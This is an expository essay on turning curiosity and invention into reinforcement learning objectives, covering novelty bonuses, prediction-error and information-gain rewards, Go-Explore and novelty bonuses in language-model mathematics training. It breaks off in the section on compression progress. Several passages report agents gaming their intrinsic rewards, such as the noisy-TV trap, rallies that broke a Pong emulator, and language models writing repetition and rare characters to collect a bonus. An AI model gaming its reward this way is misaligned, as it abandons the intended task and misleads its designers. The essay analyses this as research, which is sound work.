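# Specifying curiosity and invention as objectives for an artificial agent

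## What has to be specified, and what would count as success

Artificial curiosity is an area of machine learning in which researchers try to make a program explore and learn when it has no task, or when its task provides little guidance. They usually define a number that rises when the program does something a person would call curious, then train the program to maximize it. A more ambitious goal is invention, which requires the program to produce things that are both new and useful.

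Researchers disagree about what a curiosity objective should measure. Some reward whatever is unfamiliar to the program, and others reward learning. Some drop the fixed objective and let the search wander, or let people judge what is interesting. Still others hold that an agent needs no drive for curiosity, since a competent planner will seek information whenever it would help. Early attempts listed in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) include AM, a program Lenat described in 1976, and the curious learning systems Schmidhuber introduced in 1991. AM searched for ideas using hand-written rules of thumb about "interestingness".

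### How an agent gets its objective

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, give the ingredients. There is a set of states (what the agent's sensors and memory register), a set of actions, and a reward function that attaches a number to each state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a learning procedure adjusts the policy so that future reward goes up. What the agent maximises is the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

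G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 100.

Barto stresses that the reward comes from a critic, not a teacher. The agent learns how well it did, but not what it should have done instead. The designer therefore has to express everything they want through the reward, which is a single number.

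Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, without giving a plain yes or no. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express a goal in which two outcomes are incomparable or share no common scale. Curiosity might well be such a goal. Someone can want to understand both beetles and Bach without having any rate at which they would trade one for the other, but a reward function has to set one.

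The practical reason for wanting curiosity is that useful rewards are often rare. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the room is dark while music is playing and the bell rings. This takes 14 actions: find the switch, turn the light on to see the colour of the block that starts the music, press that block, turn the light off, kick the ball into the bell, and so on. If ten actions are available at each step, an agent acting at random would hit that exact sequence about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Until it did, it would learn nothing from a reward for the monkey's cry. Other sequences also work, so the true odds are better, but not by enough to help.

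The standard repair is to add a second reward:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward is for doing the task the designer wants done. The agent computes the intrinsic reward from its own experience, such as how surprised it was or how much it learned, and β sets the weight of this reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this formula, with the intrinsic term supplying feedback during the long stretches when the task supplies none. Variants differ mainly in the weighting. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a weighted sum with a coefficient between 0 and 1, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to shrink over time.

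The theory doesn't specify a value for β. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically tune a single value by hand, although it can strongly affect learning and the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 once and then ends, while one corner of the environment gives an intrinsic reward of 1 at every step and this reward never diminishes. With γ at 0.99, staying in the corner forever is worth 100β. If β is above 0.1, the corner is worth more than the task, and the optimal policy is never to do the task.

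Barto and Şimşek make the general point that intrinsic rewards redefine the problem the agent is solving, so it may pursue them even when this hurts its performance on the intended task. They suggest either making intrinsic reward transient or giving the agent a "developmental" phase with only intrinsic reward, followed by a "mature" phase with only extrinsic reward. Both remedies depend on the intrinsic reward fading or somebody switching it off.

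### A help with the task, or the objective itself

Those remedies also assume that the task is what matters, which is often true. If a designer adds curiosity so that the agent will find the monkey sooner, the test of the curiosity term is how soon the agent finds it, even if the term works in a way that has little to do with curiosity. But a designer may instead want an agent that explores and learns whether or not it has a task. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, write the first case as a sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward and the second as a sum of intrinsic reward alone. They add that curiosity might be most interesting where the learner has no persistent objective.

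Readers can easily confuse the two aims when interpreting results. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, with no extrinsic reward. The only reward was prediction error, the gap between what the agent's world model predicted it would observe next and what it then observed. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because staying alive is a decent strategy in some games and the signal would have given the agent information about the score. One version of the agent still collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In some other games, curious agents did worse than random.

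This is fairly good evidence that curiosity can help with tasks, but weaker evidence that the agents were curious. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the game score just a proxy for exploration, meaning a measurable stand-in for it, since the points might have nothing to do with how a curious agent explores. They also suggest that game designers lay out levels to lead a curious player onward. If so, the points and the surprises coincide because the designers arranged them that way.

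Barto doubts that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is sharp even in nature. Eating contributes to an animal's reproductive success in a short and obvious way, while play does so through a longer and less certain chain of effects. He therefore proposes a continuum on which "intrinsic" marks the indirect end. He cites simulations by Singh and colleagues, who searched for the reward functions that gave simulated agents the highest evolutionary fitness across many environments. Functions that also rewarded exploration and play could produce fitter agents than those that rewarded only the basic requirements of survival. On this account, curiosity can be a means to reproductive success and still be an end for the animal. A machine's curiosity could likewise be a means for its designer and an end for the machine, so an evaluation would have to specify whether it is assessing curiosity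 as a means or as an end.

### What psychologists mean by the word

Psychologists encountered the problem first. Barto reports that, under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Theories that traced all behaviour to hunger, pain and similar needs could not easily explain this.

Most later formulas draw on Daniel Berlyne's work from the 1950s and 1960s, which separated several things that are all called curiosity. Specific exploration aims to learn a particular thing, while diversive exploration aims to relieve boredom or get more stimulation. Ady and colleagues note that Berlyne thought the diversive kind had motives quite different from curiosity. Berlyne also distinguished perceptual curiosity, which is relieved by perceiving something, from epistemic curiosity, which is relieved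 only by acquiring knowledge, though he thought the two were closely related.

Berlyne listed novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity as triggers of curiosity. He called them "collative" because each depends on collating (comparing) information from different sources, either a stimulus with earlier ones or what someone perceives with what they expected. Oudeyer and colleagues quote his 1965 remark that all of these can be discussed in the terms of information theory, and that the uncertainty involved is subjective. That made the list very attractive to programmers, but Oudeyer and colleagues say there is still no scientific consensus on how to define curiosity operationally.

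Specific curiosity stops when the person finds the answer, but a reward for being in an interesting state encourages the agent to stay there or keep returning. Ady and colleagues give the example of a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes back to the bookshop for a different one, rather than rereading the first to find out again how it ends. Barto, making a different point, compares someone looking for a particular web site, who stops on finding it, with someone looking for the best-tasting wine, who in principle has to try every wine. Reinforcement learning is designed for the wine search, while much of what people call curiosity looks more like the search for the web site.

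### Bits, coin tosses and ignorance

Turning any of this into a formula requires a unit. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. With N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so identifying one item out of 16 takes 4 bits, or four yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, where p is the probability of each. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per toss.

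A learner can be equally uncertain about two things even though more data would help with only one of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili has one bit of uncertainty in both cases, but they can look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), while no amount of study would help them predict the next toss. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called reducible, or epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain is called irreducible, or aleatoric. Both kinds can produce surprise, which leads to the noisy-TV problem, where an agent rewarded for surprise stays with a source of randomness from which it can learn nothing.

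The definition leaves open which data it refers to, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge. Two classes of objects can overlap when the learner measures only one feature but separate cleanly once it measures a second, so the same uncertainty is irreducible in one setting and reducible in another.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the worry is justified, using a simple example. A learner draws all its training data from place A, where every label is a fair coin toss. At place B, which the learner has never visited, a single hidden bit fixes the label. The learner therefore has one bit of uncertainty about the label at B, and this uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the standard measure. No amount of data from A reduces it, because nothing at A depends on the hidden bit, but a single observation at B removes it.

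Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty itself and how the learner can get data. Uncertainty can then be noise, ignorance that more of the same data would cure, or ignorance that only data from somewhere else would cure. The last kind is easy to miss when a program only receives a fixed stream of examples, but it gives an agent that can move to new places most of its reason to be curious. Anyone writing a formula that relies on the word "reducible" will have to specify what the agent can observe.

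### What would count as an invention

Unlike curiosity, invention has no natural unit, but people have had to define it for other purposes, and two of their definitions are useful here.

Under United States patent law, an invention must be new, non-obvious and useful. "New" means different from the prior art, which is roughly everything public before the application. "Non-obvious" means not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, an imaginary figure whose knowledge examiners and courts have to reconstruct. "Useful" means useful for something in particular. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a process for making a steroid because the applicant had not shown that the steroid was good for anything. Even if the process worked, the chance that further research would find a use for the steroid was not enough to qualify.

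The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolchild who works out a known theorem unaided is creative only in the first sense.

Both definitions judge an idea relative to something else. An idea is "new" relative to a record, "surprising" or "non-obvious" to somebody with expectations, and "useful" or "valuable" for a purpose or to a person who has one. An agent with only its own experience has to act as its own observer. It can check an idea against its memory and world model, but it cannot work out from those whether the world already has the idea or whether anyone would want it. So a formula for invention either brings in information from outside or uses a proxy.

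### Four rooms

We can compare the proposals on equal terms in a toy building with four rooms. Each room has a screen that shows 20 dots, each black or white. There are 2²⁰ possible pictures, a little over a million, so a screen holds 20 bits of information for an agent that knows nothing about it.

Room 1 always shows the same picture. Room 2 shows 20 fresh coin tosses at every look. Room 3 holds 50 fixed pages of randomly chosen dots. The screen shows one page per look, in order, and starts again after the fiftieth. Room 4 also shows 50 pages in this way, but one of 16 equally likely rules produced all of them. A rule might specify the first page and make each later page a copy of the one before it, moved one dot to the right. The agent knows what kind of room each one is, but not the picture in room 1, the pages in room 3, or which of the 16 rules produced the pages in room 4.

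| Room | What the screen shows | Reducible uncertainty at the start | Irreducible uncertainty per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same picture every time | 20 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 20 new coin tosses every time | 0 | 20 bits |
| 3 | 50 fixed pages of random dots | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 50 pages from one of 16 rules | 4 bits | 0 |

A curious agent has little reason to prefer room 1, which it exhausts in one look, or room 2, which is always noise. The choice between rooms 3 and 4 is harder. Room 3 has 250 times as much to learn, all of it perfectly learnable, but most people would probably send the agent to room 4. Four bits there account for a thousand dots, and the rule may apply elsewhere, whereas studying the pages in room 3 teaches the agent only about those pages.

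That judgement is less secure than it seems, because what makes a room interesting depends partly on what its contents are for and partly on who is looking, as with the definitions of invention. If each page in room 3 were the combination of a safe, room 3 would become the interesting one, even though every dot on every screen stayed the same. And if the agent's world model could memorise pages but not represent rules, room 4 would be just like room 3 to that agent, with a thousand dots to store one by one.

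### Three tests for a specification

The first test is whether the measure ignores noise. An agent that follows it should soon leave room 2 and not come back, without anyone labelling the room as random. The table includes that label, but a real agent has to work it out from what it sees, and a long pseudo-random pattern generated by a simple rule looks just like coin tosses until the agent finds the rule.

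The measure should also favour what is worth finding. An agent needs this to choose between rooms 3 and 4, though the safes show that the information it needs may not be on the screen. A measure can pass the noise test and still lead the agent to memorise a thousand arbitrary dots. The requirement is stricter for invention, because somebody has to be able to use the result.

Finally, the measure has to remain valid when an agent optimises it strongly. A formula may rank the four rooms sensibly only because the agent can do nothing except choose a room and look. If the agent could also print new random pages for room 3, and were rewarded for each bit it learned, it would never need to run out of things to learn. Burda and colleagues observed a milder case, in which an agent that is itself the source of randomness in its environment can reward itself without making any progress. Rewarding only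 the removal of reducible uncertainty may not solve the problem. Young describes two independent coin tosses and a sensor that shows only whether they match. Once the agent has read the sensor, learning the result of one toss also reveals the other, which it would not have done before. The reading has created reducible uncertainty, so an agent rewarded for removing such uncertainty might benefit from creating some first.

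## The view that curiosity is seeking the unfamiliar

The simplest curiosity objective is a novelty bonus, an intrinsic reward for states or observations that the agent has rarely or never met. There is a strong case for it, because a reward the agent has not yet found is probably somewhere it has rarely or never been. The agent can compute the bonus from its own record of experience, so the designer does not need to know where the reward is. The bonus also tends to shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings, so it may stop competing with the task without anyone switching it off.

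### Counting visits

The plainest version is

r = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit is worth β, the fourth half as much and the hundredth a tenth. The square root comes from statistics. An agent that has sampled the reward in a state N times can estimate the average reward there with a typical error proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the estimate is least reliable. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds this bonus for each pair of state and action. With high probability, their agent acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps.

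That guarantee holds only if there are few enough states for the agent to return to each one. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so an agent that counts images will always find nearly every image new.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues got round this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). They started from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability of the same image after the model has trained on it once. If the model simply counted, N earlier sightings among n images would give ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

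N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" estimates how many times an agent has seen an image from the probability a model gives that image before and after one round of training on it. The paper calls this estimate a pseudo-count and applies the formula to models that do more than count. If training raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. This can happen even if the agent has never seen that exact image, because the model has generalised from similar ones.

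Bellemare and colleagues also connected counting with learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* summarises their result as showing that both counts and pseudo-counts can stand for information gain, meaning how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. This is probably the best theoretical argument for rewarding novelty. But these are the density model's beliefs about how often each kind of image appears, and an agent could learn a great deal about those frequencies without learning how anything works.

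### Rewarding surprise

An agent that understands doors should not find every new door exciting, and a plain count can't express this. Prediction error can. With f as the world model, the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ is

r = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

The squared double bars mean that the program squares the difference for each number in the observation and adds up the results. Schmidhuber described curious agents of this kind in 1991. In the same year, he proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead, because some things stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them.

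Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent that predicts pixels while watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will stay curious about the tree indefinitely, because no practical model will predict the position of every leaf. They sort what an agent sees into things it can control, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted the agent to be curious about everything except the last group.

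Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module tries to do this without anyone labelling the leaves. One network, φ, turns each observation into a short list of features. A second network looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The program trains both networks to make this guess accurate. Information about leaves doesn't help with the guess, so nothing in the training makes φ keep it. A third network then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

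r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η a scaling factor.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game environment, on a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. An ideal player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room, and they found curiosity crucial when the reward was this sparse. They also trained an agent in *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It still crossed a good part of the first level, and then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

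But the filter may remove too much. If the agent flips a switch that opens a door a minute later, the door's opening gives the second network almost no information about the agent's most recent action. The features could then leave out the door, although the agent caused it to open and would benefit from knowing that.

Random Network Distillation avoids predicting the future altogether. A group at OpenAI that included Burda and Edwards introduced it in late 2018. The program creates a network with random settings and never trains it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states that the agent visits, and the remaining error is the bonus:

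r = ½ ‖f(s) − f_random(s)‖²

In the version used by *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), each network outputs a list of 256 numbers. The second network learns to predict the first network's numbers, which are arbitrary but always the same for a given state, unlike the outcome of a coin toss. It predicts well only on states like those it has trained on, so its error serves as a rough count of visits to similar states. The method is still common where researchers want a bonus that needs no knowledge of the task, which is why *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

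### What happened in the games

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues also compared ways of representing what the agent saw. The agent predicted raw pixels, the features of a fixed random network, features learned by guessing the agent's action, or features from a network trained to compress images. Predicting pixels worked badly. The agent beat random play in 75% of the Atari games with the action-guessing features and in 70% with the random features, a surprisingly small gap given that random features involve no learning. The learned features, however, carried over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When Burda and colleagues ran many more copies of that game in parallel, a curious agent with no access to the score reached 11 different levels.

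In one experiment, curious agents controlled both sides of the table-tennis game *Pong*. They were rewarded for prediction error, not for winning points. Their rallies grew longer until one went on so long that it broke the emulator. This seems to me more revealing than the scores, because it shows what prediction error favours when it conflicts with the game's measure of success.

Game design also helps curious agents a lot. In most Atari games, dying sends the player back to an opening screen that the agent has seen thousands of times and can predict well, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues describe how this works in *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The more bricks the agent has hit, the more complicated and unfamiliar the remaining pattern becomes, and losing the last life restores the plain wall. In a chemistry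 laboratory, most unfamiliar states are spills and broken glass, and the laboratory doesn't reset after an accident.

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards are far apart. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple and must get through a long series of ladders and jumps to collect the first key. Most mistakes are fatal. DeepMind's 2015 agent matched people at many Atari games but scored zero on this one. With a pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level in 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus reached two. Random Network Distillation, combined with the game's own points, averaged 8,152, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no bonus. It scored no better than zero in *Pitfall!*, another game with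 rare rewards.

### Losing the way back

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argued in *Go-Explore* (2019) that novelty bonuses have two faults that a better measure of novelty would not fix. They called one of them detachment. For example, an agent might start between two long corridors, explore half of the left one, using up the bonus as it goes, and then happen to wander into the right one. By the time it has finished there, the near half of the left corridor is familiar and carries almost no bonus, so nothing draws the agent back through it to the unexplored half.

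The other fault, derailment, occurs when an agent has located the frontier but can't reliably reach it. Agents usually explore by adding some randomness to their actions, which would be useful at the frontier but can stop them from getting there. If reaching the frontier takes 100 exact actions and 5% of actions go wrong, the agent will get through about once in 170 attempts.

Go-Explore separates returning to a place it has already reached from exploring onward from there. The program shrinks each screen of the game to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and treats all screens that produce the same small picture as one cell. It stores a copy of the game for each cell. It then picks a cell, giving priority to those it has seldom visited, reloads the saved game, takes random actions from there and stores any new cells it finds. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains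 an agent to follow that route when the game includes random disturbances.

This version of Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, several times the earlier results. It relied on reloading saved games, which a robot can't do, but in a later version the agent learns to return to a cell by itself. Go-Explore gives the agent no novelty bonus during exploration. Unfamiliarity affects only the choice of where to restart, and from there the agent acts randomly. The result therefore supports the idea that unfamiliar places are worth visiting, but casts doubt on whether a reward is the best way to get an agent to them.

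### Paying language models for novelty

Since 2025 several groups have added novelty bonuses to the training of large language models, usually on mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the better answers more likely. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, point out that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are right or all are wrong. Training also tends to narrow the range of answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found that a conventionally trained model did better than the original when given a few attempts per problem but worse when given many.

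The difficulty is to decide what novelty means in a page of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. They then switched to how surprising the model found its own words:

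B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | earlier text)

Here T is the number of tokens and π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. An answer full of improbable tokens gets a large bonus. Because gibberish would too, Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness. They also found that the bonus had to fade on a schedule. The final average was 48.2% with a constant weight, the same as with no bonus, and 50.6% with a weight that started high and then dropped sharply. The designers here had to supply the fading that is supposed to be one of novelty's natural advantages.

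*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses random coin tosses to estimate N(s), the number of times a language model has reached a state s (the text so far). Each time the model reaches a state, the program tosses 20 coins and records each as +1 or −1. A separate network is trained to predict the tosses from the state. Because the tosses are random, the network learns to output their average. After one visit, the average for each coin is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After N(s) visits, the positive and negative values have partly cancelled, and the expected square is 1/N(s). The mean squared output of the network therefore estimates 1/N(s). Similar states produce similar outputs, so the estimate extends to text that the model has never written.

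Zhang and colleagues still had to filter the raw bonus. They kept only the largest values, discarded isolated spikes, and stopped rewarding repetition, needless computer code and rare characters, which the model produced only because they earned the bonus.

Hu and colleagues compare the meaning of whole answers instead. They represent each answer as a vector and give only correct answers a bonus, equal to 1 minus the answer's similarity to the closest earlier one. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers, and measures their surprise against a frozen copy of the model so the standard of novelty doesn't shift during training.

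| Study | What counts as new | Model | Average accuracy without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Tokens the model found improbable | Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rarely visited states, by estimated count | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5% → 42.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Correct answers unlike earlier ones | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1% → 51.1% |

These figures are for single answers on different sets of mathematics problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The gains are often larger when the model gets many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Zhang and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts per problem. The original model solved 53.3% of the problems, ordinary training reduced this to 50%, and training with the bonus raised it to 60%. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 60% is only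 three problems. Their method also helped a different model write database queries, including queries for databases unlike those in its training.

Hu and colleagues tested a second mechanism that resembles Go-Explore. When the model fails a hard problem, the program has it continue from a partial solution that it wrote with relatively little uncertainty. On its own, this raised single-answer accuracy by 0.9 points but reduced the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised both measures, by 4.9 and 6.8 points respectively. Restarting seems to require varied partial solutions to restart from. On another model, the combined gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

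Together, these results are decent evidence that some reward for variety helps small models with problems that a program can check. They are much weaker evidence for curiosity as an objective on its own, because in each case a test of correctness limits what the bonus can do. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found no work that compares such bonuses on a shared benchmark. It also describes INTUITOR, which trains a model only on its own certainty, close to the opposite of rewarding surprise. If both methods can improve a model, then improvement from a novelty bonus doesn't show that novelty was the right thing to measure.

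### New according to which description?

In the four-room example, suppose an agent looks 1,000 times in a single room. One possible reward for each look is 1/√N, where N counts either the agent's visits to the room or its sightings of that particular picture. Another is the squared error of the agent's prediction, with a black dot scored as 1 and a white dot as 0. Assume that the agent learns perfectly, that the rule in room 4 produces 50 different pages, and that the first page identifies the rule.

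| Room | Total bonus, counting rooms | Total bonus, counting pictures | Total squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one picture | 62 | 62 | 5 |
| 2, coin tosses | 62 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3, 50 random pages | 62 | 380 | 250 |
| 4, 50 pages from a rule | 62 | 380 | at most 5 |

In room 2, the best prediction for every dot is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The squared error stays at 0.25 per dot and 5 per screen, however long the agent watches. Counting pictures is nearly as bad, because the agent would need around four million looks to see a typical picture four times, which is when the bonus halves. An agent that counts rooms avoids this problem, but it has no preference among the rooms, so it divides its time equally between them.

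Room 4 also has the lowest total under prediction error, or ties with room 1, because the agent works out the rule from the first page and is never surprised again. The most appealing room scores low because its contents are so easy to understand. A slower learner would score higher there, which is an odd thing for a curiosity objective to reward.

Better features don't fully solve the problem. Suppose each room has its number on the wall and the agent uses the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The number alone shows which room the agent chose to enter, so the features can leave out the dots. The agent then avoids the trap in room 2, but only because it ignores all four screens, including the one with a rule to discover.

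Each result in the table depends on a decision about which differences matter. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) make the general point that when there are more possible objects than an agent could ever encounter, a count-based measure depends completely on how someone chose to group or smooth them. Pseudo-counts use a density model for this, and Go-Explore uses a shrunken screen.

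The choice of representation has large practical effects. Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty in a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading an answer. Averaging those numbers over the whole answer was more than twice as efficient at finding correct solutions as using only the numbers at the end, but incoherent answers could still look novel. In Go-Explore, the researchers replaced the tiny pictures of the screen with the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand, and also used this information to choose where to restart. The average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from over 43,000 to over 650,000. The program still looked for unfamiliar places, but it relied on people who knew the game to define what counted as a different place.

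## The view that curiosity is seeking to learn

One way to deal with the noisy-TV problem is to reward the change in what the agent knows, as Schmidhuber has argued since 1991. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he compares an agent that always sits in the dark with one that watches a screen of white noise. Both should be bored, because neither is getting better at predicting what it will see. He concedes that his earlier reward for prediction error relied on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

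Researchers measure how much an agent learns in three main ways: how much its beliefs change, how much its errors fall, and how much shorter its description of the world becomes. These measures often agree, but an agent may explore different places depending on which one it uses.

### Information gain

Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment and gives each one a probability. An observation e changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the information gain is

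IG(e) = Σ w(ν | e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

The sum is over the hypotheses ν, where w(ν) is the probability of ν before the observation and w(ν | e) is its probability afterwards. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero if no probability changes and positive otherwise.

For example, an agent might think a coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Tails would prove the coin fair, for a gain of 1 bit. Heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, for a gain of about 0.08 bits. The agent expects tails a quarter of the time, so before the toss it expects to gain about 0.31 bits. Its uncertainty about the toss is larger, at 0.81 bits. The remaining half a bit is noise, the average uncertainty that would be left if someone told the agent which coin it had. Once the agent has seen tails, every later toss gives it one bit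 of surprise but no information gain.

Some researchers instead define information gain as the fall in the agent's uncertainty, as *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) does. The two definitions agree on average but can differ on a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses, then sees evidence that leaves it evenly divided between them. Its beliefs have moved by 0.74 bits, but it is 0.53 bits less certain. A reward for certainty would penalise that observation, even though finding out that you were overconfident is a way to learn.

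A neural network has no list of hypotheses, so researchers have to approximate. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this in VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). Their world model gives each of its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) a mean and a spread rather than a single value. The program updates these after new observations, and the reward is the divergence between the new distribution over weights and the old one. To keep the calculation manageable, VIME treats the weights as independent, which they generally aren't. Weights can also change without much effect on the network's predictions, so the reward only roughly measures learning about the world.

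Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) took a simpler route. They trained several world models from different random starting points and rewarded the agent for going where the models disagreed:

r = (1/K) Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fₖ is the prediction of model k, f̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of models. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ. After enough tosses of a fair coin, they should all predict 0.5, so the reward disappears even though the prediction error remains. Models of the same design can make the same mistake, so they can agree and still be wrong. But disagreement has a practical advantage over most other measures of learning, because the agent can calculate it before it acts. Sekar and colleagues (2020) used this to plan routes towards places where their models were likely to disagree.

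### Learning progress

Learning progress is the fall in the world model's error, or the rise in the agent's competence at some task, over a period of experience. It does not require hypotheses, and any learner with a measurable error can use it.

Measuring learning by a fall in error is difficult because the errors compared must be for similar observations. If an agent looks at the coin tosses in room 2 and then at the familiar picture in room 1, its squared error falls from 5 to 0 even though it has learned nothing, and it can repeat this fall by walking back to room 2 and starting again.

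Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this by training a separate network to predict how much the world model would change. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, noise gave the world model wildly varying targets but changed its settings little in the long run, and the separate network could learn this. The agent earned reward in proportion to the expected long-term change in the world model.

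Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) instead divided the agent's possible situations and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and its own record of errors. For a region R, the progress over a period τ is

LP = (average error in R at time t − τ) − (average error in R at time t)

The program splits a region once it has collected enough examples there, so regions become smaller where the agent has spent time. The agent mostly chooses actions in the region with the greatest recent progress, and sometimes acts at random to find out whether another region has become learnable. The agent is no longer rewarded for moving from room 2 to room 1, because it now has a separate record for each room.

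Researchers tried this on a small robot dog on a play mat, with objects it could bite or bat and another robot that answered its calls. The robot began with things that were easy to learn and gradually moved to harder ones, while avoiding those from which it could learn nothing. Nobody had set this order, but the researchers had chosen the toys and the movements, and a playpen has far fewer distractions than the outside world.

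Learning progress depends heavily on how it is measured. If the agent measures it over too short a period, random fluctuations hide slow improvement, and the agent may give up on a skill that takes a long time to learn. If the regions are too coarse, averaging hides progress on one part of a region. Recent methods such as Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic are meant to estimate improvement more reliably in large networks. Forgetting is also a problem, because a network that forgets the picture in room 1 while it studies room 3 can go back, learn the picture again and earn the same reward twice.

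### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's later proposal is to measure learning by how briefly the agent can describe everything it has observed. If h is the agent's whole history and C(p, h) is the number of bits it needs to store that history with compressor p, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

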